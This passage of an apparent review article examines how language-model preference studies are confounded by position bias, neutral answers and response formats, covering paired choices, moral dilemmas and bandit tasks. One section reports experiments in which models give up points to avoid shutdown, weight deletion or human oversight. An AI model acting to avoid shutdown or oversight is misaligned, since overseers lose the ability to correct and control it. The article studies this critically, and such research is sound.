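In the portfolio study, the options became harder to tell apart as their utilities converged. *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering* (Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino, 2025) instead made choices harder by removing information. It used 7,609 reading-comprehension questions in Italian, each with two possible answers, at three levels of uncertainty. At the lowest level, the prompt included the passage with the correct answer. At the middle level, it included only the question, the correct answer and a plausible wrong one. At the highest level, both answers were wrong and unrelated to the question.

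With the passage, four of the five models lost at most about two percentage points of accuracy when the correct answer moved from first to second place. The fifth, Llama 3.1 8B, fell from 94.0% to 84.6%. Without the passage, its accuracy fell from 66.2% to 28.8%, though more than a quarter of its replies in the second order were invalid. Gemma 3 12B, a larger model, fell only from 69.5% to 66.2%.

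At the highest level the options were equally useless and there was no correct answer, so the reported accuracy measures only how often the model chose each position. Llama 3.1 8B picked the first answer in about 86% of its valid replies, if the accuracy figures count invalid replies as errors. Gemma 3 12B was much closer to an even split, picking the second answer about 59% of the time.

Position bias clearly increased across the three levels that Labruna and colleagues tested, which agrees with the portfolio results. They describe the growth as exponential, but they fitted no curve, and three levels that differ in kind could not show that the growth was exponential. The direction of the bias was less predictable. Phi-4 14B favoured the second answer at the middle level and the first at the highest.

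The same five models also judged 807 pairs of arguments from an online debate forum. In each pair, one argument had changed the original poster's mind. The prompts left out the original post. All five models identified the successful argument more often when it came second, and Gemma 3 12B's accuracy rose from 30.2% to 82.3%. The researchers suggest that models may have learned from online discussions that a strong reply often follows a weaker one. They did not test this, but it would explain why all five models favoured the second argument despite leaning in different directions on the reading questions.

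## Tasks the model must then perform

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang and colleagues had models start work on whichever item they picked, whereas in the portfolio study nothing happened after a model made its choice. They gave 20 models two large sets of paired items and compared the results with the models' scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Stronger models made more consistent choices and had firmer preferences, but position bias may explain part of the gain in consistency.

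### Questions and work tasks

The first set contained 200 questions in ten categories, such as troubleshooting, ethical judgement and relationship advice. 180 came from Quora. The other 20, which the researchers called "leisure" questions, were based on essays the models had written when free to choose any topic. Each prompt contained two questions, and the model had to write the letter of the one it preferred on the first line and then answer that question.

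The second set contained 180 tasks from GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, and covered nine sectors of the economy. The models again named their choice and began work, but the researchers cut off replies at 300 tokens, so a model did not have to complete a long task.

Within each category or sector, the researchers numbered the items from 1 to 20, then paired each item only with items that had the same number in the other categories or sectors. The ten questions that share a number form 45 pairs, so the 20 numbers give 900 pairs of questions. The nine work tasks that share a number form 36 pairs, which gives 720 pairs of tasks. The researchers randomized the order within each pair and set the temperature to 1.

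The models' preferences overlapped considerably. They tended to prefer explaining a concept over giving relationship advice, and technical jobs over real estate. The median rank correlation between pairs of models was 0.63 for individual questions and 0.46 for individual work tasks. Positions were assigned at random, so a bias toward one position could not produce this agreement. Most of the models must therefore have responded to the content to some extent.

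Wang and colleagues argue that having to do the chosen work gives the choice real consequences, so it matters less if a model recognises that it is being tested. This is plausible, but a non-reasoning model writes the letter for its choice before doing any of the work. Measuring the effect of having to do the work would require a second version of the prompt that asks only for the letter.

A model's preference for a task or outcome is also a poor predictor of how well it will perform. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) used two separate methods and found consistent preferences in five leading models. On a question-answering benchmark, two models were slightly more accurate for entities they preferred, by less than one percentage point. One model showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no significant difference. Preferences had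 no detectable effect on performance in longer tasks, which agrees with Zhou and Ackerman's results on essays and translations.

### A ranking with a term for first place

Wang and colleagues turned the choices into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for paired comparisons. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) explains that Bradley–Terry gives each item a positive strength, and an item's chance of winning is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. An item with a strength of 3 beats an item with a strength of 1 in 75% of comparisons. The log-odds of choosing item i over item j are s(i) − s(j), where s is the logarithm of an item's strength.

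Wang and colleagues added an intercept, α, which at temperature 1 is the position term b, while s(i) − s(j) is the content difference d. The Bradley–Terry model also requires all the content differences to come from one set of scores, so the difference between x and z must equal the difference between x and y plus the difference between y and z.

The researchers report α in Elo points, the scale used for chess ratings, on which every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. Llama 3.3 70B had an α of 964 on the work tasks. It would therefore choose the first of two equally attractive tasks with odds of 10^(964/400), or about 257 to 1 (99.6% of the time).

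With a bias of this size, a task that would otherwise beat another 90% of the time would win only 52% of the time after averaging over both orders.

### Are weaker models more biased?

The table shows the position term for half of the 20 models. Positive values favour the first option, and negative values favour the second.

| Model | Index score | Reasoning | Position term: questions | Position term: work tasks |
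|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | No | −71 | 410 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14 | No | 483 | 964 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16 | No | −374 | 5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 24 | Yes | 95 | 346 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37 | No | −263 | −639 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 37 | Yes | −49 | 132 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 46 | No | −34 | 320 |
| GPT 5.2 | 47 | Yes | 17 | −71 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53 | Yes | −162 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | Yes | −64 | 16 |

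Weaker models were not always more biased. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest index score, but it would choose the second of two equally attractive questions only 60% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B scored slightly higher on the index and had a much larger bias on both sets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about three times as high as Llama 3.1 8B, yet it would choose the second of two equally attractive work tasks about 98% of the time.

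Across the full list of 20, the bias still tends to be smaller when the index is higher. The correlation between the index and the size of the bias is moderate, at about −0.44 for questions and −0.48 for work tasks.

A model's bias on questions poorly predicted its bias on work tasks. DeepSeek V3 strongly favoured the second question but had almost no average bias on work tasks, while Llama 3.1 8B was much more biased on work tasks than on questions. Fourteen of the 20 models leaned toward the second question and 15 leaned toward the first work task, although several of these leans were within the margin of error. Wang and colleagues suggest that the longer descriptions of the work tasks may have strengthened the effects of position.

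DeepSeek V3's near-zero value on work tasks may also be an average of opposite effects, as Qwen 3 8B's may have been in the portfolio study.

### Reasoning or capability

Much of the tendency comes from the difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models. The 11 reasoning models had an average bias of 94 points on questions and 101 on work tasks, ignoring direction. The nine non-reasoning models averaged 230 and 417. When two work tasks are equally attractive, a bias of 101 points gives the one in the favoured position a 64% chance of being chosen, and a bias of 417 raises that to 92%.

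Wang and colleagues suggest that reasoning may let a model consider both options more fully. But the reasoning models were also stronger, with an average index score of 42 versus 26 for the others. The six weakest models all answered without reasoning, and the six strongest all reasoned. Reasoning also raises a model's index score, so capability and reasoning are not fully separate.

Comparing models with similar index scores gives some idea of what reasoning contributes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen 3.5 27B both score 37, and Qwen, the reasoning model, had far less bias on both sets. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT 5.2 score 46 and 47. Both had small biases on questions, but on work tasks GPT 5.2, which reasons, had a bias of 71 points compared with 320 for Gemini. The models in each pair come from different developers, so many other differences could be responsible.

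In a linear regression on all 20 models, with index score and reasoning as predictors, the estimated bias of reasoning models is 111 points lower on questions and 256 points lower on work tasks than that of non-reasoning models with the same index score. These differences are about four-fifths of the gaps before adjusting for index score, and the index has no clear effect of its own. However, the standard errors are 56 and 116 points, so 20 models are too few to measure the separate effects precisely.

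Reasoning does not always reduce position bias. When Buchanan and Foster asked four small models to explain their reasoning before answering, the position term grew in all four. In *OSCAR*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied models that judge pairs of responses. The most biased judge was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on examples of written reasoning. It saw each pair in both orders and chose whichever response came first in more than 99% of its judgements.

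Asking a model to explain itself may have a different effect from training it to reason. Varying how much a single model reasons is a more direct test than comparing different models.

### How position produces cycles

A model that always picks the first option will produce cycles among three items 25% of the time if the order of each pair is random. Each winner is then effectively a coin flip, so the three comparisons have eight equally likely combinations of winners. Six of these match the six possible rankings of the items, and the other two are cycles, one in each direction.

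The rate depends on how the researcher orders the items. If the researcher always listed items alphabetically, the same model would produce an alphabetical ranking with no cycles. If the researcher showed each pair in both orders and combined the answers, every comparison would be a tie. The same fixed habit can therefore look random, perfectly consistent or indifferent.

In less extreme cases, position bias adds cycles by overriding the content. The table assumes a model with one fixed ranking, in which x leads y and y leads z, each by 2 in log-odds. Without position bias, the model would choose x over y 88% of the time. Each pair appears once, in random order.

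| Position term (Elo points) | Chance of a cycle |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% |
| 101 (average for reasoning models on work tasks) | 3.3% |
| 200 | 4.9% |
| 417 (average for non-reasoning models on work tasks) | 12.6% |
| 964 (Llama 3.3 70B on work tasks) | 24.8% |

The ranking is the same in every row, yet the cycle rate rises from about 3% to almost the rate for random choice. A small bias adds few cycles because it rarely changes the winner, while a very large bias almost completely hides the ranking.

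### Capability, cycles and preference strength

Wang and colleagues counted cycles in the models' actual choices. Their pairings allow 2,400 triplets of questions and 1,680 triplets of work tasks, so a model that chose at random would usually have a cycle rate within about two percentage points of 25%.

On questions, cycles became rarer as the index rose (r = −0.67, p < 0.01). The researchers used a logarithmic scale for the cycle rate, so a fall from 10% to 5% counts as much as a fall from 2% to 1%. The correlation was also negative for six other measures of capability, including human ratings, a science exam and release date, ranging from −0.64 to −0.82. This agrees with the trend Mazeika and colleagues found when they compared coherence with exam scores.

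To check the influence of position, the researchers excluded every model whose position bias on the set being analyzed was at least 200 points, enough to give one position at least a 76% chance of winning between equal options. On the question set, 14 models remained and the correlation weakened only slightly, to −0.60 (p = 0.02). A rank correlation, which is less sensitive to a few extreme models, was −0.43 and no longer significant (p = 0.13).

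On work tasks, 13 models remained and the correlation was only −0.25 (p = 0.42). Wang and colleagues acknowledge that weak models with strong position biases may have inflated the original trend. But with so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.70 to 0.35, so the result is compatible with either no relationship or quite a strong one.

All six models excluded from the question analysis for position bias were non-reasoning models, as were six of the seven excluded from the work-task analysis. The remaining models therefore differed from the full group in how they answered as well as in how much position affected them.

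Preference strength also rose with the index, with a correlation of 0.51 on questions (p = 0.02) and 0.55 on work tasks (p < 0.01). The researchers computed preference strength with the position term removed, so these correlations are better evidence than the cycle counts that stronger models had a larger content signal.

The correction is incomplete if the effect of position varies from pair to pair. If a language model strongly favours the first option in half of the pairs and the second in the other half, its average position term could be zero. The fitted model would then treat the position-driven choices as noise and underestimate the language model's preferences. The quality shift that Yin and colleagues found in résumé choices is an example of such variation.

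Wang and colleagues also tested preferences about the amount of work. Each model chose between two versions of the same job, one twice as long as the other, and then did the version it had picked. Some jobs were tedious, such as alphabetizing words, and others were creative, such as writing metaphors. The researchers measured how much more strongly a model favoured the shorter version when the work was tedious.

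This difference rose with the index among the nine models that always reasoned (r = 0.83, p = 0.01). Among the nine non-reasoning models, the correlation was 0.58 and not significant (p = 0.10). Position bias may have weakened the second correlation, because a model that always chose the first job would pick the shorter version half the time for both types of work and show no difference.

### Whether to remove position first

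Wang and colleagues consider the results for all 20 models more representative than the results that exclude the biased models. They argue that cyclic choices are incoherent whether they come from position bias or inconsistent values. This view makes sense for predicting behaviour in an application that presents each list once, in an arbitrary order. If a model recommends a different product whenever the order changes, that affects the user whatever the cause.

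The argument is weaker if the aim is to test whether stronger models have more coherent values. The model in the previous table has the same ranking in every row, so it would be misleading to call its values less coherent because its position bias is larger.

Researchers who use models as judges often correct for the effect of position before ranking. *Who can we trust?* (2026) adjusts each pair's probabilities so that they no longer depend on the order. *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* (2024) estimates a single bias from the average probability of choosing a given position, which avoids asking every question twice. If a model's average probability of choosing the first text were 80%, the estimated bias would be 1.39 in log-odds, or about 241 Elo points.

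Liu and colleagues calculate how much order averaging reduces a judge's apparent sensitivity, which is how strongly its choices seem to respond to differences in quality. Let D be the chance that the judge picks the first of two equally good responses minus the chance that it picks the second. After order averaging, the judge's apparent sensitivity to small differences in quality is its true sensitivity multiplied by 1 − D².

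If a judge picks the first of two equal responses 90% of the time, D is 0.8 and the apparent sensitivity is 36% of the true value. Wang and colleagues' reasoning models had an average bias of 101 Elo points on work tasks, which would put the apparent sensitivity at 92% of the true value. Llama 3.3 70B had a bias of 964 points, which would put it at 1.5%.

The formula closely matched results from real judges. Liu and colleagues estimated position effects on one set of prompts and tested them on another. Accounting for position raised the estimated sensitivity of 14 of the 15 judges they could compare, with Llama 4 Scout's rising from 0.36 to 0.67. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot answers, accounting for position also moved GPT-4 ahead of Anthropic's claude-v1, as in the ranking from human votes.

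A statistical correction cannot always recover a preference. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, the judge that nearly always picked the first response, had an estimated sensitivity of zero in the same test, even when the analysis included position. It may have been unable to tell the responses apart, or its choices may have varied too little to reveal that ability.

*What Proves You Wrong* (2026) judges every pair in both orders. It reports separately the pairs where the winner reverses or either order produces a tie, because averaging out the effect of position would hide which comparisons the judge cannot resolve.

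Some evidence suggests that the network represents a task's position partly separately from its content. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 27B to choose which of two tasks to complete. Using activation patching, they took the internal state at the marker that ends the user's turn and copied it into a run with the same tasks in reverse order. This switched the model's choice in 57% of 9,611 cases.

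In a smaller test, the same procedure switched about 84% of choices. When the researchers replaced both tasks in the second prompt with unrelated ones, about 31% of choices still switched, which suggests that part of the saved state encoded which position to pick, regardless of the task. When they kept the tasks but changed the labels from A and B to 1 and 2, about 75% switched. Most of the effect therefore depended on the particular tasks and not on the letters.

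A model may compare two tasks on their content, prefer the second and then store its decision as "pick the second", so the part of its state that represents position is not a measure of position bias. Gilg and colleagues show that the network holds information about both the position and the task by the time it answers, but they don't show which of the two determined the decision.

To account for position effects when counting cycles, researchers could simulate each model's choices from its fitted Bradley–Terry scores and position term, then compare the number of simulated cycles with the number observed. The scores alone are not enough because they form a single ranking, which cannot contain a cycle. Extra cycles in the real choices would suggest that position effects change or that the preferences do not fit one ranking, as *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*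 proposes. Wang and colleagues have published the models' responses, so other researchers could run this comparison.

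## Policy disputes and point-scoring games

Stronger models made more consistent choices in the studies by Mazeika and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, but tests built on policy disputes, moral dilemmas and simple games have not found the same steady improvement. Some of the exceptions depend on how a test scores neutral or unchanging answers, since a capable model may give either for reasons unrelated to weakness.

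Nikolaev (2026), in *Are LLMs ready for HARDCHOICES?*, asked models about disputes that divide people within the same political camp, such as whether to keep nuclear power stations and whether to legalise sex work. Germany has closed its nuclear plants while France still runs its own, so a reasonable person could support either side. The models answered on a five-point scale from support for one side to support for the other, with indifference in the middle.

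Large and small models alike were often incoherent on these disputes and rarely declared neutrality, even though earlier research had suggested that larger models have more identifiable viewpoints. When models did take a side, they largely agreed with one another. This suggests that content influenced many of their answers, although a shared position bias could also produce agreement if every model saw the sides in the same order.

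### Three ways to average 3 out of 5

On a scale like this, a middle answer is a choice in its own right, unlike sampling the options almost uniformly or always picking the one in the same position. The average can hide this difference, for example when a researcher asks each question in both orders and recodes the answers so that 1 always means strong support for the same side.

| Behaviour | Average in the first order | Average in the reversed order | Overall average | Standard deviation within each order |
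|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the middle answer | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Picks all five answers evenly | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.4 |
| Always gives the first answer | 1 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

The three behaviours are easy to tell apart in the individual answers. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) warns of a similar problem in measuring political stance, where an average lean of zero may mean either that every response was balanced or that one-sided responses cancelled out.

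Reversing the scale leaves the middle answer in place, so it cannot show whether a model picks 3 out of habit. Such a model would look neutral on every dispute. A researcher could detect the habit by moving the neutral answer to another place in the list, or by adding questions on which a neutral answer is plainly wrong.

### Training for political neutrality

Developers often train assistants not to take sides on controversial subjects, which could lead a model to give middle answers even when it can compare the options. A questionnaire such as HARDCHOICES cannot test this explanation, because it records a model's answers but not how training changed them. Neutral answers were rare, however, which suggests that any such training had little effect on how models answered these disputes. Nikolaev chose issues that are not inherently ideological, so training aimed at party politics might not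 extend to them.

Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, came closer to a test by comparing models before and after instruction tuning. They showed each model posts by politicians and asked for its stance in five wordings, at temperature zero. The models could answer support, oppose, neutral or not sure. Instruction tuning raised the share of neutral answers from 3.1% to 22.1% in Gemma 3 12B, from 0% to 11.4% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 5.1% to 16.2% in Qwen 2.5 14B.

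Gemma's agreement across the five wordings fell from about 61% to 50% after tuning. With neutral and unsure answers excluded, agreement was 68% both before and after. The tuned model was therefore no more likely to support a post under one wording and oppose it under another. It more often gave a neutral answer under some wordings and took a side under others, which lowers a simple consistency score.

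Osman and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to make models politically neutral may explain the extra neutral answers. The comparison cannot confirm this, because instruction tuning changes much else about a model. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) shows that developers could train for neutrality. One of its experiments sampled ten responses to each prompt and trained a model to prefer those that neither endorsed nor rejected an action. The trained model took no stance in 45% of its responses, but it also behaved badly in other ways because it had learned to avoid commitment.

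Differences between developers' models also suggest that training plays a part. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), six models wrote about 107 issues in the Swedish election. GPT's texts were mostly neutral or ambivalent on 77 issues, while Grok's mostly favoured the proposition on 50. GPT was also the most predictable of the six, giving the same type of response in at least half of its texts on 84 issues. Its neutrality was therefore a stable pattern rather than a sign of random choice.

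A model that writes neutral text may still represent political differences internally. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) used a probe, a classifier applied to a model's internal states, to score 84 prompts on a partisan scale. The instruction-tuned model wrote balanced answers to all of them, but nearly all the internal scores fell on the Republican side. A forced-choice test doesn't allow a balanced answer, so it can make the same model look partisan.

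Removing that option does not restore the even split of an untrained model. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) measured the probability of answering "yes" to political questions. Llama 70B averaged 55% before instruction tuning and 50% after it, but the standard deviation between questions rose from 9 to 41 points. The tuned model strongly favored one answer on most questions, where the base model had been close to even. OLMo's base model, however, answered "no" all 1,222 times.

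### Trading points for a cost

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, tested whether models give up points in a game to avoid a stated penalty. The model had to answer 1, 2 or 3, received that many points and was told to maximise its score. In five versions of the game, answering 3 brought a penalty, such as temporary shutdown, human oversight, reduced computing power or possible deletion of the model's weights. In a sixth version, answering 2 brought free time. The researchers varied the intensity of the penalty or reward from 0 to 10 and collected 50 answers at each level.

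A logistic regression models the log-odds of answering 3 as β₀ + β₁ × intensity. The switching point, the intensity at which the model takes the three points half the time, is −β₀/β₁. For Gemini 2.5 Pro facing reduced computing power, β₁ was −0.42 and the switching point was 6.6. The fitted probability of answering 3 falls from 94% at intensity 0 to 19% at intensity 10.

Choices varied significantly with intensity in 23 of the 48 combinations of eight models and six games. Mikaelson and colleagues count 15 of those with a switching point inside the tested range, though their table lists 16. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the points when the chance of deletion was 40% or less and gave them up at 50% or more. Claude Opus 4.1 gave them up once the chance reached 10%, but its choices did not vary significantly with intensity in the other five games.

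The researchers also sorted the 48 combinations by the size and smoothness of the response. They classed only five as meaningfully coherent and 17 as weak. Some of the "weak" responses were very large. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of taking the points under capability restriction moved by 100 percentage points across the range. This response did not qualify for a higher class because its pattern was "unstable", a label that applies when the rate reverses direction even slightly. With 50 answers per level, one stray reply can cause a reversal where the rate is otherwise flat.

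The only response in the highest class, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, also came from the capability restriction game. The prompt printed for that game defines the intensity scale in terms of shutdown time, apparently copied from another version, so it is unclear whether the model was responding to capability restriction or to shutdown.

### What a flat response means

In 14 of the 48 combinations, the choice rate did not change between intensity 0 and 10. The slope is zero in all of these cases, so their interpretation depends on the choice rate itself. A model that picked digits at random would take the three points about a third of the time at every intensity, whereas a model that always or never takes them is completely consistent and far from indifferent.

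GPT-5 almost always accepted human oversight in return for the points. It may have been following the instruction to maximise its score, it may have given oversight no weight, or the stated penalty may have been too small. In the shutdown game, the rate at which GPT-5 took the points fell significantly as the penalty rose, but the fitted curve still puts that rate at about two-thirds at intensity 10. Its estimated switching point of 12.3 is beyond the end of the scale. A larger penalty or a smaller prize might have revealed a switch.

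GPT-3.5 Turbo shows the opposite kind of flat response. The fitted coefficients imply that it took the three points in well under a fifth of runs in all five penalty games, even at intensity 0, where there was no penalty. Refusing at that level gives up points without avoiding any penalty, so it cannot reflect a trade-off. The model may have reacted to the mention of a penalty, misread the prompt or favoured another digit.

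GPT-4o's result for shutdown has the same weakness, although it is one of the 23 significant results. Its fitted curve is only about 10% at intensity 0 and falls from there. The result shows that intensity had some effect, but most of the model's refusals did not depend on it.

In the prompt, answer 3 always came last in the list and always earned the most points, so a habit of picking the last or largest number would look exactly like a preference for points. Giving the most points to answer 1 in half the trials would separate the two. Free time was always the reward for answer 2, which creates a similar problem.

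Mikaelson and colleagues interpret flat responses as a lack of preference structure, but they also suggest that heavy safety training may have outweighed competing interests. They propose repeating the test on models from before that training. Until someone does, flat responses are weak evidence for either explanation.

In a follow-up, the researchers told the models that this was the final round. If models avoid shutdown only to protect future points, the avoidance should weaken. Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed, and GPT-4o began to avoid oversight at an intensity of 3.8 instead of 7.3. GPT-5's response to capability restriction was no longer statistically significant, which the researchers count as support for the idea. But they collected only ten answers per level this time, and the slope changed only from −0.20 to −0.16. With so few answers, even an unchanged slope would have been only borderline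 significant.

The results are only weak evidence against a link between responsiveness and capability. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro responded significantly in none of the six games, while Gemini 2.5 Pro responded in all six and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in five. GPT-5 responded in fewer games than the older GPT-4o, but only because it took the points so reliably in the others.

### An earlier test of moral consistency

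Exceptions to the capability trend had already appeared in moral dilemmas in 2024. Zhou, Guo and colleagues, in *Unveiling the Bias Impact on Symmetric Moral Consistency of Large Language Models*, gave twelve models 687 scenarios with a clear answer and 680 ambiguous ones. In one clear scenario, a teacher who catches a student cheating can report it or assault the student. In one ambiguous scenario, a dying mother in constant pain asks for help ending her life.

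The researchers changed each prompt in three ways: they swapped the two texts, swapped the letters A and B while leaving the texts in place, or swapped the whole lines so that each text kept its letter. They counted how often the model chose the same action as before. The first three rows of the table give the scores that pure habits would produce, and the other rows give results for the ambiguous scenarios.

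| Behaviour or model | Texts swapped | Letters swapped | Whole lines swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the same action | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Always picks the same place | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Always picks the same letter | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemma 2B | 31.9% | 88.2% | 39.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.6% | 59.3% | 60.3% |
| Llama 2 70B | 20.9% | 11.8% | 90.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32.9% | 51.2% | 75.1% |
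| Llama 3 70B | 75.7% | 88.1% | 65.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 87.6% | 87.9% | 86.3% |

Gemma 2B mostly followed place and Llama 2 70B mostly followed the letter, a difference that swapping only the texts would not have revealed.

Zhou and colleagues measure each bias with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which describes how far one probability distribution is from another. They measure place bias by comparing the letters-swapped score with the other two, and letter bias by comparing the whole-lines score with the other two. They use the results to adjust the average of the three scores. But the divergence doesn't show which score is higher. By this measure, Llama 2 70B has a strong place bias because its letters-swapped score is far from its whole-lines score. A real place bias would make the letters-swapped score high, but it was the lowest of the three.

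The adjustment is also small. The study reports average consistency of 60.7% for ambiguous scenarios and 84.8% for clear ones, compared with plain averages of 61.7% and 85.2% for the published scores. A model that always answered A, regardless of content, would have a plain average of 33%.

The letter probabilities of the ten open models would allow a cleaner separation. Let p be the bonus for first place and l the bonus for the letter A, which together make up the position term b. For the action that starts in first place with the letter A, the log-odds at temperature 1 are

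- d + p + l in the original prompt
- d − p − l with the texts swapped
- d + p − l with the letters swapped
- d − p + l with the whole lines swapped.

The average of all four values is d. Adding the original and letters-swapped values, subtracting the other two and dividing by four gives p. Adding the original and whole-lines values, subtracting the other two and dividing by four gives l.

The study measured confidence as the probability of the chosen letter. Across the ten open models, average confidence explained less than 1% of the variation in consistency. Gemma 2B was highly confident even in ambiguous cases, where it mostly chose by position, while the small Phi-2 had low confidence but was fairly consistent. High confidence with the options in one order is therefore a poor predictor of whether a model will give the same answer when they are swapped.

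Oh and Demberg, in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, also concluded that the way options were presented had distorted earlier results on moral judgement. The problem persists in newer models. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten frontier models on twenty dilemmas, with opposite questions such as "do you approve?" and "do you oppose?". The form of the answer had widespread effects, and asking models to reason changed these effects without removing them. Several of the newest models passed the test of reversing the question but still had a bias toward one verdict that the test could not detect.

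### Why capability helps in some tests and not others

Whether the larger Llama 2 model was more consistent depended on the questions. When Zhou and colleagues swapped the texts in clear scenarios, consistency rose from 75.4% in the 7B model to 88.2% in the 70B model, but in ambiguous scenarios it fell from 35.6% to 20.9%. Buchanan and Foster's portfolio study also found that position changed decisions only when neither option was clearly better. Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes varied so widely that a random pair is usually much easier to decide than a dispute chosen because reasonable people disagree about it.

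Response formats also differ. GPT-3.5 Turbo kept to the same action in 97% of clear moral scenarios when it repeated the text of its choice, compared with an average of 78% when it answered A or B. Huang let models state their decisions in free text and had a separate model classify them, with results close to those from a graded scale. When a neutral answer is available, a model can also move between neutrality and support, which a two-option test would not record.

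The studies also measure different things. GPT-5 has almost no slope in the oversight game, but it would pass a test of repeatability almost perfectly. Researchers cannot count cycles on a five-point scale or in the points game. Osman and colleagues measured agreement between wordings. Agreement rose with size in DeepSeek's distilled models, from 23% at 1.5B to 47% at 14B, but was highest at intermediate sizes in Gemma and Qwen. Those two families still showed no steady rise when neutral answers were excluded, so neutrality training cannot fully explain the pattern. No model in this comparison had more than 14 billion parameters, which is a narrow range for detecting an effect of capability.

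A few families in which the larger model does worse are compatible with a general trend toward lower cycle rates in stronger models. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.67 on questions. Assuming normal distributions, a correlation of that size means that the stronger of two randomly chosen models would have the lower cycle rate about 73% of the time.

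## Repeated choices with feedback

In the points game, the prompt listed what each answer would earn, but in a multi-armed bandit the model has to learn this by trying the options. The name comes from slot machines, also known as one-armed bandits. A player faces several machines with unknown chances of paying out, picks one each round and sees only what that machine pays. The player can exploit the machine with the best record so far or explore others that may be better.

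This design is sequential, so a model may keep choosing one option because it has given high rewards, because of its position or label, or because it already appears often in the transcript.

### Five buttons with hidden payoffs

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 13B on this problem, all now several generations old. The hard case had five options. The best option gave one point 60% of the time, and each of the others did so 40% of the time. Most runs lasted 100 rounds.

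The researchers built 32 prompt designs from five yes-or-no decisions:

- whether the options were buttons or advertisements
- whether the prompt hinted at the need to explore
- whether the model saw a raw list of past rounds or a summary with the number of tries and average payoff of each option
- whether it named one option or gave a probability for each
- whether it could reason before answering.

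GPT-4 was expensive to run, so they tested it on ten representative configurations, with ten runs of each.

They compared the models with three simple algorithms. The greedy algorithm tries every option once, then always picks the one with the highest average payoff so far. Upper Confidence Bound (UCB) adds a bonus to each option's average payoff, and the bonus is larger for options it has tried less often. Thompson sampling picks each option with the probability that it is the best, given the payoffs so far.

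### Two ways to fail

In a suffix failure, the model never chooses the best option again after some round. The statistic SuffFailFreq(t) is the share of runs in which the model does not choose the best option from round t to the end, and the researchers usually set t at the halfway point. Running the experiment longer is unlikely to help, because a model that never tries the best option receives no new evidence about it.

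In a uniform-like failure, the model keeps choosing every option about equally often instead of narrowing its choices to the better ones. To measure this, the researchers took the least-chosen option's share of rounds in each run, averaged it over runs and multiplied it by the number of options. The result is 1 if all options get equal shares and 0 if every run leaves some option unchosen. If the least-chosen of five options gets 4 rounds out of 100, the result is 0.2. Good algorithms also spread their choices early on, so a high value indicates failure only if it stays high as the rounds pass. A model that rotated through the options in a fixed order would also score 1.

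The table gives results for the hard case after 100 rounds. Evenness is the second statistic. Reward runs from 0, for always picking a worse option, to 1, for always picking the best.

| Chooser | Suffix failures | Evenness | Rounds spent on the best average so far | Median reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.28 | 62% | 0.47 |
| UCB | 2% | 0.18 | 76% | 0.55 |
| Greedy | 48% | 0.05 | 100% | 0.40 |
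| GPT-4, basic prompt | 50% | 0.03 | 52% | 0.63 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt with summary | 60% | 0.07 | 99% | 0.60 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt, giving probabilities | 0% | 0.41 | 45% | 0.33 |
| GPT-4, successful prompt | 0% | 0.33 | 69% | 0.47 |

The basic prompt used buttons, a raw history, no hint and no reasoning. In a longer, 500-round test, GPT-4 with this prompt had suffix failures in more than 60% of 20 runs. GPT-3.5 did worse than GPT-4, and Llama 2 much worse.

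GPT-4 failed about as often as the greedy algorithm, but not always for the same reason. With the basic prompt, it picked the option with the best average in its record in only 52% of rounds, often staying with one that had a lower average. When the researchers added a summary, that share rose to 99%, so GPT-4 behaved almost exactly like the greedy algorithm. It still abandoned the best option in six runs out of ten.

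### What a short run hides

GPT-4 with the basic prompt looks better than either of the algorithms designed for the task when judged by reward alone. Suppose a model settles on the best option in half of its runs and on a worse one in the other half. It earns about 60 points per 100 rounds in the good runs and 40 in the others, for an average of 50. Thompson sampling earns about 49 in its first 100 rounds because it is still testing the options. Over a longer run, the model stays at 50 per 100 rounds while Thompson sampling approaches 60. GPT-4's reward did fall well behind in the 500-round test.

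Uniform-like failures can also go unnoticed. A model that always spread its choices evenly would earn 44 points per 100 rounds, five fewer than Thompson sampling, and a single run's total varies by about that much through luck alone. In the table, the GPT-4 configuration that gave probabilities earned only about three points fewer than Thompson sampling, a difference too small to establish with ten runs.

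The average also combines runs that ended in opposite ways, so in the half-and-half example, hardly any single run would earn close to 50. A plot of how often each run chose the best option would show two separate clusters, roughly as Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw for GPT-4.

### The prompt that worked

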